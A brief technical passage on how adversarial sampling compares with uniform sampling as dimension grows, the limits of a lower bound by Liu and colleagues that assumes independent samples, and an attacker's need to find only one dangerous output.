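Adversarial sampling helped more in higher dimensions but still became less efficient as the dimension grew. With very few samples, it can do worse than uniform sampling because it may concentrate on a few extreme directions. Liu and colleagues' lower bound assumes independent samples, so it doesn't apply to a search that uses earlier results to choose new samples. An attacker also needs to find only one dangerous output rather than the shape of the whole set.
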